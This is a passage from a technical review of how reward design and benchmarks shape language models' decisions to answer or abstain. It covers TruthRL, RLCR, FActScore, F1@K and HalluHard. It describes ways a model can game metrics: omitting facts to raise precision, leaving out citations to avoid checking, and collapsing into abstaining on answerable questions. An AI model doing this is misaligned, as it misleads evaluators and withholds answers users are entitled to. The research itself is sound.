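In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from SimpleQA's, tested the two rewards in otherwise matched training. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from the factual benchmark CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, both from memory and with retrieved documents. Their binary reward gives −1 instead of 0 for anything that is not correct, but this makes no difference after GRPO averages and scales the rewards.

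| Right / wrong / abstained (%), average of four test sets | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

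The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in all four settings, and the three-way reward greatly increased it. This is good causal evidence that the reward changes when a model answers.

The three-way reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. The two versions score equally when each wrong answer loses 0.13 points for Llama answering from memory, or 0.29 points for Qwen with documents. With larger penalties, the three-way version scores higher.

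Some of the improvement came from better answers. CRAG includes comparisons such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which encourage guessing. On these, training with the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so correct answers replaced most of the eliminated errors. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

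### Did the model decline the right questions?

A lower error rate does not prove that a model abstains well, because abstaining at random also reduces errors. The two-stage test in *I-CALM* requires a best guess after each abstention, which can show whether the model tends to abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly.

The researchers count the forced guesses as withheld answers. They add the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, then subtract 1. A model that abstains on a random 70% of questions withholds about 70% of its wrong answers and gives about 30% of its right ones, so it scores 0. A model that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones scores 1.

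The *I-CALM* researchers did no training and changed only the prompt. The table shows their results for GPT-5-mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Answered | Wrong, share of answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| *I-CALM* | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |

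The model gave the lowest share of wrong answers when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but it then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, given the same option, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

Removing the confidence request, the payoffs or the principles from the *I-CALM* prompt lowered the targeting score. Without the payoffs, GPT-5-mini answered 76% of the questions and its score fell to 0.33. Without the confidence request, it answered only 25% and its score fell to 0.30.

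The stated payoffs affected the model, but not in proportion to their size. The researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, using a prompt without the principles. The share of answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%, although a model should then answer only when it is more than 99% sure. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, the share fell to about 29%. The best strategy at that reward is to abstain on every question, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers.

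The two-stage test assumes that the forced guess is the answer the model would have given if it had not declined. If declining first makes the guess less accurate, the model's abstentions will look better targeted than they were.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked the same question about TruthRL. They compared its abstentions with the answers that the model gave before training. The number of errors left after training can be written as

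errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

where net corrections are wrong answers that training fixed minus right answers that it spoiled. Suppose a model originally gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then declines 30, of which it would have got 25 wrong. That leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. If training also corrects a net four answers, 11 errors remain, or 16%.

Across three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. For a comparison without training, the researchers withheld the same number of the original model's answers, choosing the least certain ones. They judged certainty by how much the meaning varied between repeated replies. Of the withheld answers, 84.6% were wrong, so TruthRL was no better than this method at choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from net corrections,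 which averaged about five per hundred questions answered.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

This result led Zhang and colleagues to a simpler method. They train a model with the binary reward, which makes it answer everything, and then withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Their most reliable confidence measure was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

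The next table compares errors as a share of answers given. In each row, the researchers set the filter so that both systems answered the same number of questions. R-Tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it kept getting wrong, and UCPO is a recent variant of reinforcement learning for abstention.

| Method trained to abstain | Its errors | Errors with accuracy training and a probe |
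|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The comparisons also included two other versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Across all 27 comparisons, the filtered model did better in 17 and led by 1.5 points on average. This lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which the filtered version was ahead by an average of 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The two approaches are therefore about equally accurate overall, but a company can change the filter's threshold without retraining the model.

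The probe needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and the researchers had to refit it after accuracy training. For Llama, that training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, such as the probabilities it assigned to its words. The binary reward taught the models to answer everything, but their activations still contained usable information about which answers were doubtful.

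### Rewarding honest confidence

Another option is to train the model to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model must always give an answer and a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

which is correctness minus the Brier score. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it is the average over all confidence thresholds derived earlier.

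The best strategy is therefore still to give the most likely answer and report its true probability p, which scores p² on average. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.09 this way, compared with −0.40 if it claimed to be certain.

This does not work with every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an honest confidence of 30% would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. An absurd answer with 0% confidence would get 0, so the model would earn a higher reward by being deliberately wrong.

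The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which comes with paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed to answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
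| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After binary training, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate, as happens when a model assigns full confidence to nearly every answer. RLCR corrected this and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On HotpotQA, a second model trained to predict errors did almost as well, but this approach requires running two models.

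RLCR does not teach a model when to abstain, so someone still has to apply a threshold to its confidence figures.

### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

In principle, developers can choose how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *a*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with three values of *a* and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents.

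| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest net score, but that version was also trained to maximise net score. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, about 51.6 points to 49.2.

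Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with questions answered from memory and found that the reward gave much less control over how often the models answered. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rates of the three versions differed by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth they differed by 7 points, but the version with the highest reward for abstaining answered most often.

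*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. If a share p of the model's attempts in a group are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the result that GRPO calculates for each abstention. This adds 0.4 when 30% of attempts are right and subtracts 0.6 when 80% are. Adding the bonus to the reward instead would also raise the group's average on hard questions, which would weaken the encouragement for the few right answers. When the researchers tried that, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

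The test of TIAR used AbstentionBench, a collection of question sets on which a model should sometimes decline to answer. The main measure was an F-score for abstaining on the right questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat the ordinary three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets by this measure and on 11 of 24 by accuracy. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of an improvement.

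According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F-score in five of six categories, but in the main table it leads outright in only one with Llama and two with Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, so variation between runs may explain why a bonus at 30% of full strength did worse than either no bonus or the full one.

### Conversations with missing information

The mix of training questions matters as well as the reward. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations in which a user reveals a mathematics or programming task piece by piece. Models often attempt a full solution too early and then fail to recover when the remaining details arrive.

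The researchers simulated whole conversations during training. If the user eventually supplied every detail, the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer. In the other conversations, the researchers made the task unsolvable by withholding some details, and the model earned 1 point for abstaining. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B's results changed as they varied the share of unsolvable conversations. Retained accuracy is accuracy on tasks revealed in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy on the same tasks given all at once.

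| Training | Retained accuracy | Abstained when unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| No unsolvable conversations | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% unsolvable | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% unsolvable | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% unsolvable | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training on accuracy alone made the model less likely to abstain when it lacked information. Making 10% of the training conversations unsolvable improved both accuracy and abstention, apparently because the model stopped filling conversations with premature solutions. At 50%, the model abstained on almost all unsolvable tasks but lost most of its ability to finish solvable ones.

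Simple arithmetic helps explain the decline. Suppose a model cannot tell the two kinds of conversation apart and solves half of the solvable ones. If a share m is unsolvable, always abstaining scores m points on average and always answering scores (1 − m)/2, so abstaining scores higher once m exceeds one-third. If the model could partly tell them apart, m would have to be larger before always abstaining scored best, but raising m would still favour abstaining.

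### Collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that penalising errors can train a model to abstain on nearly every question, including ones it can answer. This is a risk when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. Abstaining on everything then raises the average reward from below 0 to 0, which looks like progress to a developer watching the reward.

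Training a language model to decline hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones, which wouldn't happen with a perfect learner. This is because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

A model that has stopped answering is slow to start again. If it answers with probability s, the reward's effect on its tendency to answer is proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

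The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They also followed 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from about 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. All three repetitions gave the same result.

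In a single run with the larger 7B model, the probability collapsed just as quickly and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 100% but a mean of 65%.

GRPO creates a further problem, because it can erase the size of the penalty. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer that loses L points. The average reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong answer's result is

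(−L + L/8) ÷ (L√7/8) = −√7

or about −2.65 for any L. A single right answer gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, training treats every penalty as if it were 1, and the threshold becomes 50%. A developer who set L = 9 to require 90% confidence would be encouraging answers at 60%. The same cancellation occurs if the developer changes the reward for abstaining instead, which may be part of the reason why Zhang and colleagues found that it had so little effect.

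TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that it uses a penalty of 1, which the cancellation leaves unchanged, and suggest that its training questions were probably easy enough for answering everything to score better than refusing. The suggestion about easy questions is less convincing for models trained without retrieved documents. On the CRAG test, always answering from memory gave net scores of about −29 for Qwen and −15 for Llama, yet the models trained with the three-way reward still answered 34% and 55% of the questions. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, or collapse may depend on details of the experiment. For example, Che and colleagues made the model choose between an answer and a refusal with its first word, and have not tested refusals in free text.

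Their remedy resembles RLCR. During training the model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only afterwards. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because equal weights add little reward for improving on the model's hardest questions. With equal weights the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With their version, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%.

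### Thresholds on new subjects

Training on one kind of question may leave a model too cautious or too bold on another. The clearest failure in the TruthRL experiments came from R-Tuning, for which Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to each CRAG question it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model then abstained on 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

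TruthRL had trouble with harder questions instead. Its reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model that judged its chances well would be right on at least half of the questions it attempted. TruthRL's models met that level on CRAG in all four settings. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, precision ranged from 34% to 49%, and all four net scores were slightly below 0.

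RLCR's confidence figures also became less reliable away from the training material. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 points on the six other sets. A company that set its threshold using HotpotQA could get far more errors on other subjects than it expected. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects but noticeably lowered accuracy there.

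### Testing the effect of leaderboards

None of these experiments shows whether developers choose differently because of a published ranking. Comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini cannot show this either, because the two models differ in many ways besides the scores their developers were watching.

A controlled test would vary only how the leaderboard ranks models. Organisers could give 40 teams the same base model, training data and computing budget, then randomly assign each team to one of two leaderboards. The leaderboards would use the same questions and offer the same first prize, but one would rank models by accuracy and the other by net score. To separate the effects of rankings and training rewards, the organisers would give every team the same training reward and let teams choose only the other training settings and which version to submit.

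The organisers would then test the submitted models on private, everyday questions with no scoring rule in the prompt, and require a best guess whenever a model abstained. If the accuracy teams' models matched the others in correct answers once these guesses were counted, but gave more wrong answers when free to abstain, the leaderboard would have caused the difference. A second round could let teams choose their own rewards, to measure the full effect of a leaderboard, including its influence on training.

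Wei, Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on two models, with and without documents. In all four settings, the binary reward gave the highest average accuracy and the three-way reward gave the highest average net score. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked a model that abstained on at most 2% of questions, while one choosing by net score would have picked a model that abstained on 37% to 69%. Evidence is still missing on whether developers choose models this way.

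Studying changes to existing leaderboards would be a cheaper but weaker test. Researchers could check whether error rates fell after Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, and whether they fell more for companies that advertise their position on the index than for others. Even a clear difference could have other explanations, because the companies that advertise their position may also face more pressure from customers to reduce errors.

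## Whether long answers can be scored the same way

Most of the tests discussed so far use questions with one short answer. People also ask assistants for biographies, explanations and advice, which take several paragraphs. A reply with 20 claims may have 15 right and 5 wrong, so a single grade of correct, wrong or abstained can't describe it. Marking the whole reply wrong for one false claim would treat one error the same as 19. It would also fail most long replies. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being right, a reply with 20 claims would have no errors only 36% of the time.

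A model can also abstain from part of a long answer by leaving out whatever it doubts. If it is sure of a composer's nationality but only 40% sure of her year of birth, it can write a true biography that omits the year. This is harder to score than "I don't know", because a reader cannot tell whether the model doubted the detail or left it out to save space. Vague wording also makes scoring harder. "Born in the 1950s" is a safer claim than "born in 1953", but a grader who only counts claims gives both the same credit.

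For a long answer, precision is the share of its claims that a source supports, and completeness is the share of wanted facts that it supplies. Completeness is harder to measure. The evaluator knows the number of questions, N, on a short-answer test, but a request for a biography doesn't come with a list of the facts it should contain. The methods below differ mainly in how they make up for the missing list.

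### FActScore

The usual procedure for scoring long answers goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and scored the replies in three steps:

1. Split: annotators divided each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. A language model wrote the first draft of the list. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.
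2. Check: other annotators marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
3. Aggregate: the researchers calculated the share of supported facts in each biography and averaged these shares, leaving out people for whom the system had declined to answer.

A biography with 30 facts, of which Wikipedia supports 24, scores 80%. On average InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated the checking and used it to score biographies of 500 more people.

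FActScore measures precision, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by declining more often or stating fewer facts. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. In their tests, facts near the end of a biography were less likely to be supported than facts near the beginning, so stopping early would have raised the score.

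They therefore recommend reporting the response rate and the number of facts alongside the score. The table uses these figures to estimate how many supported and unsupported facts each model gave per person it was asked about.

| Model (2023) | Answered | Facts per biography | FActScore | Supported, per person | Unsupported, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 39 | 14 |
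| ChatGPT | 84% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 22 | 9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100% | 16.6 | 47.7% | 8 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 18 | 21 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same FActScore, but GPT-4 gave about 17 more supported facts per person. Alpaca scores slightly higher than Vicuna even though it gave fewer than half as many supported facts. In each pair, as with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, one model gets more right and more wrong, and the choice between them depends on how harmful an error would be.

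The FActScore software includes a length penalty that partly closes the loophole. According to its instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* page, the software lowers the score of a reply with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences, unless the user turns this off. The penalty rarely changes the ranking of systems, according to the same instructions. It does not apply above 10 facts, so a biography with 11 facts can still score higher than one with 60.

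### F1@K

F1@K adds a measure of completeness. It comes from the 2024 paper that introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. The evaluator chooses a target K, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. If an answer makes T claims and a source supports S of them, then

precision = S/T

recall = S/K, capped at 1

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. While S is below K, this simplifies to 2S/(T + K), which is SimpleQA's F-score with the target K in place of the number of questions.

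Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, and answer B makes 60, of which 45 are supported.

| | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall, K = 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

A wins at K = 10 and B wins by a wide margin at K = 64. They tie at K = 11, so the ranking depends only on whether a complete answer needs more or fewer than 11 facts. An error penalty can also reverse the ranking. If each supported claim earned one point and each unsupported claim lost L points, B would lead only if L were below about 2.6.

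K also determines how sure a model must be of a new claim for adding it to raise the answer's expected score. While the answer has fewer than K supported claims, the threshold is half its current score, as with SimpleQA's F-score. Once it has K, recall cannot rise further, so a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far. For answer B, the threshold is 36% at K = 64 and about 75% at K = 10.

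According to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), the LongFact researchers set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models. The paper calls this brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants. A model's score can also change when someone adds a model that gives longer answers to the group. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the group could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

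The same paper has an example of why recall is necessary. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods for making models more factual. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, cut its biographies to a single sentence with an average of 0.6 claims. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, this model had the highest precision, 37% against 28% for the untrained model. But its F1@20, which also takes recall into account, was 0.04, against 0.33 for the untrained model.

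F1@K has the opposite weakness, because true but irrelevant claims also count towards K. A biography of a footballer could reach K with facts about the city where she was born. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in about two-fifths of the long replies. When they stopped counting these claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests.

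### Errors in splitting and checking

The counts T and S are uncertain. Amatya and colleagues ran the same automated splitter twice on the same replies, and it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. When they checked the claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long replies, and their ranking changed. Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

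An automated checker gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Measured precision is therefore probably too low, and a model trained on it would learn to leave out facts that are true but poorly documented.

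Scoring long answers requires a convention for empty replies, as scoring the always-abstaining model did on short questions. Amatya and colleagues give a reply with no claims a precision of 0. This choice can greatly change the score of a model that rarely answers. FAITH's average precision on general factual requests was 10% under this convention and 78% when they left out the empty replies. FActScore skips refusals, which is close to the second option.

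### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the test of three-turn conversations mentioned earlier, checks long answers more strictly. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks the two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

For law, research and medicine, an automated judge searches for the cited source, reads its full text where possible, and checks that the source exists as cited and supports everything in the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model cited the right paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

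The hallucination rate in these three subjects is the share of checked claims that were hallucinated. In programming, it is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, function or installation command. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 500 of the 950 conversations and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per reply. The table shows the results for two leading models of late 2025.

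| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

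GPT-5.2-thinking did better from memory, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with search. Most of the remaining errors were in what the models said about their sources. On research questions with search, 7% of Opus's claims cited a source that failed the first check, but 29.5% were not supported by the source they cited.

These rates are high partly because the questions concern specialised material. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can hallucinate at a rate of around 1% on LongFact even without search, because LongFact's topics are well documented online. Their judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

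HalluHard does not penalise abstentions. Under the judge's instructions, an abstention is not a hallucination, and the instructions for extracting claims exclude hedges and expressions of uncertainty. A reply that only expresses doubt would therefore add no claims to check. In programming, where the hallucination rate covers whole replies, declining to write any code would lower the rate.

Omissions carry no penalty either. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can look more precise by making fewer claims, and argue that checking a fixed number of claims per reply reduces this problem. Sampling stops long replies from dominating the total, but it does not remove the incentive to omit. Suppose one model makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes the same 5 plus 15 more, of which 10 are supported. The longer reply has three times as many supported claims, but a random sample of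 five of its claims will contain 25% hallucinations on average, while the shorter reply will have none. A model could also avoid scrutiny by leaving out citations, because the judge checks only claims that have one.

Fan and colleagues' results on legal questions give little support to their suggestion that models that reason more have more opportunities to hallucinate because they write longer, more detailed answers. As GPT-5.2's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the number of different sources it cited rose from 647 to 920, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. More reasoning may have made each claim more reliable, offsetting the effect of length. Testing the effect of length alone would require asking the same model, at the same effort,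 for short and long answers to the same questions.

The format of a question may also affect how readily a model abstains. In a separate test of 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often than in the long conversations. GPT-5-mini, which abstained on more than half of SimpleQA by default, had a hallucination rate of 75.9% on HalluHard. The comparison is loose, because Fan and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning and on different subjects, but how often a model abstains on short questions is evidently not a reliable guide to its long answers.

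### Benchmarks that score omissions

Two papers from 2026 try to measure what an answer leaves out. Jafari and colleagues replace the target K with a list of reference facts. To build the list, they retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract facts from them, and remove duplicates. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer states or clearly implies, so true but irrelevant claims no longer raise it.

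They also weight the facts by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The researchers rescale both ratings to a 0–1 scale and add them. A fact rated 5 for relevance and 4 for salience gets a weight of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and one rated 2 and 1 gets 0.25. If these are the only two facts, an answer that includes just the first has an unweighted recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 1.75/2, or 88%. Leaving out a minor detail therefore lowers weighted recall much less than leaving out an essential fact.

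The next table gives unweighted results for three of their six models on 200 LongFact prompts.

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

Gemini wrote the longest answers and had the highest recall but the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini had nearly the same recall with far fewer claims, so recall depended more on which facts an answer included than on its length.

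Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This holds on two of their three sets of prompts, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Some of their figures suggest problems with the evidence. GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 13% on biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study, where human annotators had given the much older ChatGPT 58%. The checker marked most claims as unsupported and far fewer as contradicted, so the retrieved passages probably left out much of what the models wrote. The reference lists may be skewed too, because the extraction prompt favours unusual facts over the general statements that an ordinary biography would include.

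*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark for factual completeness, and objects to treating an answer as a flat list of facts, which cannot represent their order or grouping. For example, first-aid instructions could contain every required step and still be dangerous if the steps are in the wrong order. The paper proposes a structured scoring guide instead. Such a guide could describe a complete answer better than a number can, but someone would still have to decide what belongs in it.

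### How many facts readers want

Researchers could set K using evidence about readers instead of the median length of model answers. They could write versions of the same answer with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 verified facts, most important first, and randomly assign them to people with a real task, such as introducing a speaker at a conference. They would record how well each person did the task, how long it took and what else the person had to look up. K would be the number of facts beyond which the results stopped improving. It would probably differ between tasks, since someone introducing a speaker needs fewer facts than someone writing an obituary.

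Researchers could instead build a reference list by asking people, before they see any answer, what they want to know. This would show which omissions matter, whereas K gives only a number.

Neither study would measure the harm from false claims, which would require further versions with a known number of errors. F1@K cannot account for that harm separately, because K sets both how much detail an answer needs and how much confidence the model needs to include a claim. A reader who wants 64 facts for a medical decision may also need all of them to be reliable, but raising K to 64 encourages the model to include low-confidence claims.

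An evaluator could separate the two choices by giving one point for each fact readers want, up to K, and deducting L points for each unsupported claim. If readers want all the supported facts, answer A would score 8 and answer B 30 at K = 64 and L = 1. With L = 3 instead, A would score 6 and B 0.

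## Whether abstentions can be judged correctly

An evaluator who gives credit for abstentions has to recognise them and decide whether the model had good reason to abstain. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model should abstain only if it doesn't know the answer. Other questions should not get a direct answer from anyone, because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", a question used in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, has no single answer because more than one film has that title, and even a model that knew more could not tell which one the user means.

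Whether a question is answerable also depends on the sources a model may use. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analyses 800 questions in six languages that two established datasets list as unanswerable. Some were ill-defined or had a false premise, but others had answers on the web that were missing from the supplied Wikipedia article, so a model with web search should answer them.

People don't always agree on which questions have no answer. For SelfAware, a test introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), researchers collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept only the 1,032 that three analysts all independently considered unanswerable. This made the labels more reliable but removed borderline questions, which users also ask.

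### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0, an influential early test, gave full credit for abstaining on the right questions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced it by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to a test in which a system answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Hired writers made each unanswerable question relevant to its paragraph and checked that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader asked for the treaty's name might give the Act. When systems or people answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched one of these plausible wrong answers.

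On an unanswerable question, SQuAD 2.0 gives 1 point for abstaining and 0 for any answer. On an answerable one, abstaining earns 0, even if the system can't find the answer, and an answer earns up to 1, depending on how closely its words match the reference. If a system estimates a 40% chance that the paragraph contains no answer and a 35% chance that its best answer is right, abstaining has the higher expected score, 0.40 points against 0.35. But if it estimates a 100% chance that the paragraph contains an answer, guessing is at least as good as abstaining, as it is under accuracy.

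A system that always abstained would score 48.9%, the share of unanswerable questions in the test. The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3%, and people scored 89.5%. The same kind of system had scored 85.8% on the original SQuAD, where every question had an answer. Systems improved quickly, and *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports a score of 83% in 2019.

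Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. If the same share holds for the whole test, a perfect system would lose about 3 points for correctly answering such questions. The human-written questions were still harder than program-generated unanswerable questions, on which the best system scored at least 15 points higher.

### Precision, recall and over-abstention

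When a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, there are five possible outcomes. On answerable questions, let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. On unanswerable questions, let G be the number the model answered anyway and D the number it declined. The usual measures are:

- Abstention precision, D/(A + D), is the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.
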